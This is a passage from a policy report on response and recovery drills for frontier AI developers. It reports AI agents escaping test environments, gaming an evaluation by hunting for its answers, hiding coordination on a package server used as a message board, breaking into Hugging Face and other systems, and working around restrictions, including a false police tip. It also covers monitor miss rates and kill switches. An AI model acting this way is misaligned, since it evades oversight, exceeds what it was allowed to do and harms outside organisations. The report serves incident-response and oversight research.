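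Neither the section on frameworks nor the one on incident reports requires a developer to rehearse its response or test its recovery, whereas Regulation SCI requires designated participants to join a test every year. A developer could argue that the duty to "implement" its framework includes practice, and a careful one would probably practise anyway. But the law leaves the method to the company, so a well-written but untested description could be enough to comply.

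The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. Short of that, most of what an AI developer might have to recover from falls outside the definition:

| What went wrong | When it counts, short of a catastrophe |
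|---|---|
| Customer service down | Never |
| Research cluster compromised | Only if the intruder reached the model weights and somebody was hurt or killed as a result |
| Weights stolen or altered | Only if somebody was hurt or killed as a result |
| Released model withdrawn | Only if one of the other conditions applies |
| Agents outside their permitted environment | If the loss of control hurt or killed somebody, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and this materially raised the risk of catastrophe |

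The deception rule exempts evaluations designed to bring out deception. If a thief copied a developer's best model, the developer would have no duty under these provisions to report the theft unless somebody was harmed. Its published framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights, but protecting weights is different from recovering after a theft.

When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's warning that tight deadlines lead to unreliable reports if companies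 are expected to have already found the root cause. But the form does not have to cover whether the system is working again, how long recovery took, or how the developer knows that the cause is gone.

Outsiders will learn even less. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office will publish only an annual summary of anonymous, combined information. Researchers would need to compare a developer's drill results with its real recoveries, and they couldn't do that from these summaries.

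SB 53 could still make a voluntary drill more reliable. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and CalMatters (2025) reports that violations can lead to fines of up to $1 million. If a developer's framework said it would rebuild a compromised cluster once a year in front of an outside observer, skipping the drill could break the law, and so could falsely claiming to have held it. The developer could drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep drills out of the framework, because a developer that never promised a drill doesn't violate its framework by skipping one.

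### New York, Europe and Congress

Other authorities may require what California's SB 53 omits. New York has its own law for developers of the most capable models, the RAISE Act. MultiState (2025) described the bill as similar to SB 53, but the governor could still ask for amendments at that point, so the comparison is weak evidence about the final law. The EU has a separate set of commitments in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

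The Axios report mentions a proposal in Washington to require a kill switch for advanced AI, which has support in both parties and from some in the industry. A kill switch is a containment measure, so even a successful test of one would not cover recovery. A developer can also have a switch that does not work, and Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after its kill switch failed to stop an agent.

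In September 2026, the main sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is probably advancing too fast for government to keep up. They don't mention recovery or drills, but a drill with common rules and outside observers would be a much smaller commitment than an agreement on how fast to build new models, and it would need some of the same trust between competitors.

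## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face incident reveal about response and recovery?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were looking for the answers to their test.

OpenAI's staff linked the two companies' cases about a day after the alert that started their response, but the agents had first reached the internet more than eleven days before that alert. They got there through a server that OpenAI had just rebuilt because agents had compromised it. The abilities that failed here were recognising an incident and restoring a system safely, and the October drills in finance test neither.

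### From the first alert to the last checkpoint

The server ran a commercial product called Artifactory and supplied agents with software packages, so they could install tools without direct internet access. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the evaluation and let the run continue |
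| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after the package server goes down |
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt server comes online |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert starts OpenAI's response |
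| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their cases |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Staff report that the main model's whole family is shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another checkpoint from that family |

Almost everything known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their own 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert, the rebuild and everything the responders did from 19 July onwards.

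### Recognising an incident

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the package server as a message board, and saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June responders found that agents in the evaluation were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. Incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although staff elsewhere in the company had noticed it twice.

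OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, and its version is fairer for 27 June, when the responders had the important facts but misjudged them. They had an excuse, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious traffic, so every alert has a possible innocent explanation. An innocent explanation also misled NYSE's staff about their failed check in 2023.

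A finance-style connection test would not have exposed this weakness, because participants know about the test in advance. A hidden test like those under TIBER-EU might have, if the simulated attack had looked like an ordinary evaluation.

Hugging Face did better at detection. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort real security signals from daily noise. Even so, the attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. If slow paging was part of the problem, a simple test on a Saturday could have revealed it.

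### Restoring a service safely as well as quickly

OpenAI's rebuild of the package server was a success by the usual measure of recovery. Responders opened the incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a new server running 5 hours and 26 minutes later. They took the old one offline, kept its storage for investigators, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. They told Artifactory's developer, JFrog, about the fault on 6 July.

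Agents reached the internet through the new server 46 hours and 50 minutes after it came online. They used a different weakness that nobody at OpenAI or JFrog knew about. The rebuild had therefore removed one cause of the incident but left two others: an undiscovered fault in the software, and agents that kept searching for one.

OpenAI later worked out that the agents kept looking for illegitimate ways to get answers because they could not find legitimate ones. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the server had been repaired, but agents of this kind still had the same reason to attack it.

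NIST's advice to fix root causes before putting a system back into production is harder to follow than it sounds, because responders may reasonably believe they have already done so. In this incident, they had some evidence for that belief. At 12:56 on 6 July, more than eleven hours after the rebuild, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the new server and failed each time.

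The package server would have passed a connection test on 6 July. The October drills check that messages get through, but the server was safe only if certain messages were blocked. An organiser could add a connection that is supposed to fail, but judging by those three attempts, the server would probably have passed that test too. A trial in which the same agents attempted the same tasks on an isolated copy of the server might have exposed the fault. The agents got out within about a day of the evaluations resuming, so a trial of two or three days would have had a fair chance of catching it, though a trial of a few hours could easily have missed it.

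OpenAI was far more cautious the second time. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation completely and at first denied all outbound network access to work in that research environment. It then removed Artifactory from the environment and began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. The technical report gives no completion date for the rebuild, so the total recovery time is unknown. The incident did not affect OpenAI's products, so its customers would not have noticed how long recovery took.

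### Finding every copy of a model

OpenAI evaluated two models that took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, and the other was an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. Shutting down the research model meant finding every checkpoint, every job that used one and every model derived from it.

Shutting down the research model took several attempts. By 23 July staff had locked the weights and reported that all work involving the model's family was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, which suggests that the earlier shutdown had been incomplete or had covered something slightly different. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) updated the statement in which it had first admitted responsibility, announcing that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. The next day it found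 an additional checkpoint still running with little traffic.

The last checkpoint may have been harmless, and OpenAI does not link it to any attack. But six days passed between the report that the model family was shut down and the discovery that it wasn't. In a drill that relied on the participant's own report, OpenAI would have recorded a success on 23 July.

Responders also had to trace what agents had left behind, not just the model family. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had stored on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. In the early hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 28 July, OpenAI had also identified four accounts on four outside services that the agents had used during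 the incident, and it was still notifying service owners.

Connection tests can't reveal a copy missing from a participant's list, because each participant tests only the systems on its list. A better test would be to have an outsider hide a harmless checkpoint before the drill and have participants search for it.

### Reaching another company

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch three days before they realised that they were investigating the same incident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's own agents were the attackers. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.

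OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and they discovered the connection through a routine clean-up step. While going through files from an outside account that the agents had used, OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It told OpenAI that it had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

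OpenAI took roughly ten days to tell Hugging Face about the attack, mostly because it had not noticed it. Readers of Tom's Hardware's headline, which gives the ten-day figure, could mistake this for slow communication. The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's production systems came on the morning of 11 July, and OpenAI did not get the alert that started its response until more than eight days later. It then took about a day to connect the alert to the attack.

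The delay still caused problems for Hugging Face, which had to tell its users about an attacker it could not identify and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When OpenAI came forward five days after the notice to users, The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

A drill that tested only the contact list would have gone well, since the companies had no trouble reaching each other. The drill would have needed a second stage in which they checked evidence, such as account names and network addresses, for matches. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement would not by itself have covered this exchange, because Hugging Face isn't a member.

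A realistic connection test would have warned Hugging Face of one problem before the emergency. The company wanted to use leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack, which had left more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. Sending the commercial models an old attack log beforehand would have revealed the block, while a harmless question would have shown only that the service was up. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models for security work.

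The public also had to wait for a full account. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' openness. The criticism of OpenAI was fair at the time, but four weeks later the company published a much more detailed technical report, which includes several facts that embarrass it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules for incidents deal mainly with recognition and containment. Some were in force when it published the technical report in August, and others were still plans:

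- Systems that monitor models' written reasoning now notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Responders may also end the experiment themselves.
- OpenAI was developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or task, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.
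- It planned to set out which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must join the response, and who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration.

The rule about pausing is the most valuable of these. Under it, staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. It could also have made a large difference on 19 July. If it had applied to that day's alert and staff had taken the full 30 minutes for notification and another 30 to investigate, they would have paused the evaluation by 13:03. Responders actually began stopping the runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This comparison slightly favours the new rule, because OpenAI wrote it for a different kind of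 monitor and a decision to pause takes time to carry out.

OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitoring knowing what had happened, and an earlier page helps only if the person who receives it takes it seriously.

Clearer rules about who decides matter most for restoration. The technical report does not identify who approved restarting the evaluations on 7 July, or what evidence that person needed to see. Naming an approver would help, but the approver also needs a standard to apply. The plan includes regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own security controls, which might find the next unknown fault in a rebuilt server. It does not mention rehearsing the human response, though a 30-minute limit would be easy to time in a drill.

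### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic had similar trouble recognising incidents. It began reviewing records of its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. Containment was fast, but the review found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks.

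The review was also incomplete. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found that batch in August because it was gathering evidence for METR, an outside organization. OpenAI had similarly missed a checkpoint, and both companies had thought their searches were complete.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, several of them on US government websites. Most involved what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Among other things, the models sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal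 and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

The best-documented case is a false tip about an unsolved murder, with dates given in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip to a Philadelphia police site on 18 July while inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The full delay was 81 days, which the police described as a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" and called unacceptable.

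The tip did no known harm because the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, but that safeguard was the police department's, not Anthropic's. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent 81 days treating an invented witness as real. As with OpenAI, most of the delay came before the company knew. Anthropic was slower than OpenAI once it knew, although it also had other agencies to notify and its incident was much less urgent.

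A finance-style test could not have prepared Anthropic for this call. A broker knows which exchanges and clearinghouses it deals with, so it can test each connection in advance. An agent with internet access can affect any organisation that has a website, so its developer can't draw up a complete contact list. The developer can still practise finding the right person at an organisation it has never dealt with, and telling that person enough to repair the damage.

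Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Making restoration depend on evidence is better than setting a date, but outsiders can't check the condition unless it has a measurable standard. So far Anthropic has tried its new detection and blocking tools on the cases it reported, and they blocked every one, just as OpenAI's rebuilt server had blocked the weaknesses its responders knew about.

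## What would a joint recovery drill for AI developers consist of?

In a joint recovery drill for AI developers, several companies would contain the same simulated incident and rebuild the affected systems, and somebody outside each company would check the result. This outside check is the hardest part to copy from finance. When a broker tests its backup site, the exchange confirms the test trade, so a second organisation has its own record of what happened. AI developers have no common exchange. If Anthropic restored a training cluster, nothing would change at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so neither could tell whether the restoration had worked.

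### Who could confirm the result?

Cloud providers are obvious candidates because many developers rent computing power from them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers keep large training runs in specific cloud data centres and set up a direct line to the operator, who could physically shut down the hardware on request. In a drill, the operator could confirm that the call arrived and the machines stopped.

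Confirming what had been running on the machines would be harder for the operator, and may get harder still. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all back some form of confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide a workload even from the cloud provider's administrators. The same hardware can produce a signed statement of which code it is running. That would be good evidence that the right software came back, but it would not reveal a forgotten copy on another machine. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models, so as cloud providers they would sometimes be confirming a competitor's result.

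Shared suppliers could test whether warnings reach developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists cloud providers, training data, evaluation suites and third-party tools among the things developers have in common. The supplier of a shared tool could send every participant the same test warning on the same morning and record who acted on it. Nvidia's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, already names the company's security bulletin as a way to notify other developers of severe hazards. But even if a supplier knows that a customer installed a patch, it doesn't know whether the customer removed the intruder.

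Large customers can check whether a model is reachable, and a real suspension in June 2026 gave them reason to. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Vercel, which resells access to many developers' models, told users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that Fable 5 was unavailable through its gateway and that other Anthropic models still worked.

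This is useful outside evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's systems would have refused a request, because Vercel may have removed the model at its own end. In a drill, the customer would have to send a request and record the refusal. Customers also can't see a developer's internal systems, so none could have confirmed that OpenAI had shut down the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

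The remaining option is an outside referee with access to the developer's systems, and a bill in Congress contains a reasonable procedure for one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model after a serious incident. The developer would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would then verify this by audit, telemetry (automatic activity records), on-site inspection or other forensic review. The bill requires large developers to maintain the ability to shut a model down, but it doesn't require them to rehearse. Separating confirmation from verification would still suit a drill, because a developer can sincerely report that a shutdown is complete when it isn't, as OpenAI's staff did in July.

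The most workable arrangement is probably a referee who scores everything, with cloud providers and customers supplying records for the parts they can see.

### What have researchers proposed?

Several papers since 2025 call for exercises of this kind, but they are much more specific about scenarios than about what counts as success.

Gekker and colleagues recommend both tabletop and operational exercises, with scenarios such as model theft and a compromised training pipeline. The exercises should expose gaps in response plans, clarify who has authority to decide, and give responders practice. The paper also lists actions that an AI provider may have to take, including isolating the machines that serve a model, revoking access, freezing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and returning to a known-safe checkpoint. These actions would be easy to turn into drill tasks, but the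 paper sets no time limits or pass marks for them.

Mehta comes closest to a scoring system. The paper adapts bank regulation to AI developers' internal systems, and its exercises would simulate an insider stealing from a developer, an attack on the training pipeline through a supplier, or a sudden jump in capabilities at several developers. They would measure four things, which in ordinary security usage mean roughly the following:

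- Time to triage is how long it takes somebody to judge how serious a report is and pass it to the right people.
- Mitigation uptake is how many of the organisations that need a fix apply it.
- Compromise dwell time is how long an intruder keeps its access.
- Disclosure quality is how accurate and useful the affected company's account is.

Dwell time is the most useful of these measures for recovery, because it does not end when a system is restarted. OpenAI had its package server running again within hours in July, but the compromise that followed had a dwell time of more than eleven days.

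None of the four measures covers whether the rebuilt system works, so a developer could score well by switching everything off and leaving it off. Mehta also proposes comparing teams that use the new system with teams that respond as they do now. This comparison would provide better evidence than most studies of emergency exercises do, but the paper contains no experiments.

A drill also needs an agreed trigger for the emergency response. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger one. They recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises to check that these work. It makes sense to write the protocols first, because a drill can't test whether staff declare an emergency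 on time until the developer has defined what counts as one.

Other proposals supply smaller pieces:

- *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any worried member of staff be able to trigger a short pause through one named contact, with more senior approval for longer pauses. A drill could test this by giving the alert to a junior engineer.
- *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that developers share with governments the ways they have worked out that things could go wrong, as material for tabletop exercises and simulations.
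- Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, wants organisations to exchange their "if this happens, we will do that" plans beforehand, including how they would reach the decision.
- Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe official Chinese guidance that divides emergencies involving generative AI into four phases, the last of which is recovery and reconstruction. The paper itself concentrates on prevention, which it compares to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes.

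None of these has been tested as a joint drill. The two tabletop exercises that CISA ran in 2024 are a partial precedent for the tabletop ones, but developers have not publicly held a joint operational exercise. Anyone measuring progress should count tabletop and operational exercises separately, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does in its criteria for rating preparedness. One criterion is whether emergency exercises with AI scenarios have taken place since 2024, and another is whether there are records of system recovery or verified corrective action.

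### A worked example with six developers

The following drill is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and the time limits are starting points that a pilot would have to adjust.

Six developers each build a replica cluster of 40 machines, using the same software and settings as their real research clusters. The replicas hold a small stand-in model and fake credentials, and have no route to the internet. A referee's team stages a break-in on each replica. The team exploits a weakness in an internal service to create an administrator account, steals a credential, tampers with the three most recent of ten checkpoints, and starts a copy of the stand-in model under a misleading job name. It also plants in the logs a network address belonging to one of the other developers.

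The responders know which two weeks the drill will fall in, but they don't know the hour or what the team has done. They have four tasks.

| Task | Start signal | Minimum activity | Proof required | Time limit | Inconclusive if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a named model | The referee sends an alert naming the model | Stop every workload using the model or a version derived from it | The referee's requests fail on every access route, and machine records show no such job for an hour | 90 minutes to stop everything | The referee can't see every machine, or the hidden job had already crashed |
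| Revoke credentials | The referee identifies one stolen credential | Revoke it, end its open sessions and remove any accounts created with it | The referee tries each one and the system refuses it, while a valid credential still works | 1 hour | The valid credential fails too, or the referee can't try them in time |
| Contact another developer | The referee releases the logs containing the planted address | Reach the other developer's security team and pass on the evidence | The other developer identifies the matching record in its own logs | 4 hours | The other developer doesn't answer, or the referee failed to plant the matching record |
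| Restore the cluster | The referee sends the first alert of the drill | Rebuild or check every machine, close the way in and resume from an untampered checkpoint | A standard training job gives the right result, and the referee's attackers fail to get back in for 72 hours | 24 hours to reopen, then the 72-hour attack | The original attack never worked on this replica, or the attackers didn't repeat it |

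#### Halting the model

A developer has to find a model before it can stop it. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, powerful AI systems run across many machines, so "there's no single plug to pull". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres, but someone still has to know which machines it is on. The misnamed job tests this, because a developer that searches only for the model's official name would miss it.

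A replica would also need a small imitation of each access route that the developer normally uses. Customers could reach Fable 5 through four of Anthropic's own products and three outside cloud platforms, and resellers such as Vercel added more routes.

The 90-minute limit comes from the June order. An Anthropic source told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that officials called at 13:00 Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived more than four hours later, so this is evidence of what a government may demand, but it is weak evidence of how fast a company can comply. Ninety minutes is too long when agents are already breaking into something.

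The word "every" in the minimum activity also matters because a developer might stop only some of its work. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), OpenAI responded to a possible critical cyber capability in its Astra model in August 2026 by pausing the internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls. It moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. This may have been the right decision, but it would not pass a drill that required a complete halt. The alert therefore has to state which kind of stop the referee wants.

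In the drill, developers must stop the model without deleting it, because wiping the machines immediately might destroy the evidence they need to find the original weakness. The Kill Switch bill would also require developers to preserve the weights and telemetry after a shutdown order.

#### Revoking credentials

To confirm that a credential has been revoked, the referee has to try it and see the system refuse it. A "credential revoked" message shows only that somebody gave the command. The referee also tries a valid credential, in case the login service is down and refusing everyone.

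The referee should also keep open a session that began before the revocation. Many systems check a password only at login, so an intruder who is already inside may stay there after the password stops working. This would also be a good test of commercial products such as Agent Kill Switch, from the software company MuleSoft. Axios reports that it blocks an agent's credentials, and that MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

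#### Contacting another developer

Existing deadlines for reporting AI incidents are much too long for warning a victim, because they were written for notifying governments. Zhang and colleagues give New York's limit as 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes 24 hours for telling a government agency. An intruder can do a great deal even in 24 hours, so the drill allows four hours to warn a victim.

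The clock starts when the referee releases the logs. If it started when the responders noticed the address, a developer that took three days to notice and ten minutes to call would get an excellent score. The referee should also record when the responders notice the address, so that a late result can be traced to slow detection or a slow call.

Each of the six developers makes one call to another developer and receives one. If the recipient has nobody on duty, the caller's result is inconclusive and the recipient fails. The caller and recipient also have to match their evidence, the step that finally linked OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations in July.

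#### Restoring the cluster

The restoration task combines an ordinary recovery test with a repeat of the attack. Running the training job shows that the cluster works. Choosing the right checkpoint shows that the developer has worked out when the tampering began, and the organiser can verify this because it did the tampering. The 72 hours of attack test whether the developer has closed the way in.

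This matches what a careful company does after a real break-in. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face closed both paths the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials. It also checked its public models and datasets for changes and found none. Gruetzemacher argues that speed should not be the only measure of recovery from far larger disasters, and the same is true for a 40-machine cluster.

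The attackers should use the original route first and then look for others, as the agents did at OpenAI. They should also repeat each attempt, because any defence that depends on an AI monitor may catch an attack on one trial and miss it on another. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, twelve only some of the time and the other 20 never.

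Three days of failed attacks don't prove that no way in exists. A team of human attackers may also find fewer ways in than thousands of AI agents would, so the referee should report how much effort went into the attack.

### Scoring two participants

Suppose that two of the six developers get these results.

| Task | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model | Pass, 40 minutes | Pass, 75 minutes |
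| Revoke credentials | Pass, 20 minutes | Inconclusive |
| Contact another developer | Pass, 2 hours | Pass, 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Restore the cluster | Fail: reopened after 5 hours, attackers back in at 31 hours | Pass: reopened after 19 hours, attackers kept out |

Developer A was faster at everything. It rebuilt all 40 machines from its standard template, loaded a clean checkpoint and completed the training job. But the template included the vulnerable internal service, so the rebuilt machines had the same weakness. The attackers created a new administrator account 26 hours after the cluster reopened. A test that stopped when the training job finished would have recorded a five-hour recovery and ranked A well ahead of B.

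Developer B spent most of its 19 hours finding out how the intruder had created the account, then removed the weakness from the template before rebuilding. Its result was inconclusive because the referee's connection dropped before anyone could try the stolen credential and came back only after the hour was over. The system then rejected the stolen credential and accepted the valid one, so B had revoked the stolen one at some point, but nobody had checked whether it did so in time.

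Both developers passed three of the four tasks. A single score of 75% would make them look equally good, even though only one of them had an intruder in its cluster. The referee should publish the results task by task and use the word "recovered" only for a developer that passes the restoration task. The referee would then report that A contained the incident but did not recover, and that B recovered but the speed of its revocation is unknown.

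A can still try again. Suppose it finds the weakness, rebuilds by hour 40 and keeps the attackers out for the next 72 hours. The referee should record this as a recovery at hour 40 after a failed first attempt. A missed the 24-hour limit and took more than twice as long as B, even though it reopened first.

Comparing developers is fair only if the planted fault is about equally hard for each of them. Their clusters differ, so a fault that is obvious in one might be well hidden in another. The referee can make the comparison fairer by confirming beforehand that the attack works on every replica, and by giving each developer several planted faults of different kinds. Even if all six developers passed, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, by the calculation given earlier.

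### Live systems or replicas?

The main argument for a replica is that the referee can do real damage to it. Three of the four tasks would be dangerous on a live system:

- Halting a popular model would cut off its customers. Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, and although a drill would last hours rather than weeks, some customers may rely on a model for essential work. The Kill Switch bill tells the government to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and lists moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model among the possible measures.
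- A planted weakness in a live cluster is a real weakness, and a genuine intruder could find it before the responders do.
- Revoking the wrong credential could stop a training run that has cost millions of dollars, or lock out the staff who would have to repair the mistake.

Using AI agents as the attackers would add another hazard. Axios reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models broke into real systems during pre-release testing. If a drill used capable agents on a live network, they could cause a real incident. A replica needs strong isolation for the same reason. Human attackers or a fixed attack script would be safer for a first attempt.

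Replicas are also easier to reset, so a developer could run the same drill ten times with different faults. This would give far more evidence than one live test a year. Frequent repetition matters more for AI than for finance because, as Mehta points out, AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years.

But a replica contains only what the developer remembered to copy, so it excludes some of the most important failures. A replica built from OpenAI's own list of systems in July would have left out the checkpoint that its staff overlooked, and the company would have passed the halting task.

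The replica is also much smaller than a real cluster, which may have many thousands of machines. Staff can check the replica's 40 machines by hand. At ten minutes per machine, one person would need almost seven hours to do that, but about 70 days of nonstop work to check 10,000 machines. The developer could automate the work or share it among more people, but the replica wouldn't show whether the automation works at full size.

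The replica also removes commercial pressure. Nobody at Developer B lost money while it spent 19 hours looking for the weakness. With customers waiting or an expensive training run idle, managers might have told it to reopen after five hours, as A did. Somani and colleagues also warn that AI models may operate differently in testing environments. If models help run or monitor the cluster and can tell that they are in a test, a replica is a less reliable guide to an incident that the models themselves cause.

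A mixed drill would avoid some of these problems. The referee could use the replica for the damaging parts and test the safer ones live:

- The contact task needs no replica at all, because the call should go to the real duty team.
- The referee could plant a decoy credential with no privileges in the live system and check that the developer can revoke it.
- A developer could halt a retired or little-used model across its real machines, after warning the remaining users.
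- The referee could pick 20 live machines at random and compare their software and settings with the replica's. If five of them differ in ways that matter, the replica result says little about the real cluster.

Real withdrawals could supply further evidence if a referee scored them by the same rules. Fable 5 would have been a good case because the start signal is on record: Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the order's arrival time as 17:21 Eastern. Before reopening, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that it says blocks the reported way around the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards. The restoration task requires this kind of test, in which the original attack is repeated on the repaired system. A referee would also have recorded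 when the last request succeeded on each access route and counted any routes that Anthropic had forgotten.

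## Would developers take part, and would outsiders believe the results?

Some developers would probably take part, since several already let outsiders examine them on negotiated terms. On 16 November 2026, for example, OpenAI signed agreements for four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to study its models from inside the company. But the developers most willing to join a recovery drill are likely to be those that expect to do well, and they will want a say in what the public hears, both of which make a good published result harder to believe.

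### Who joins and who declines

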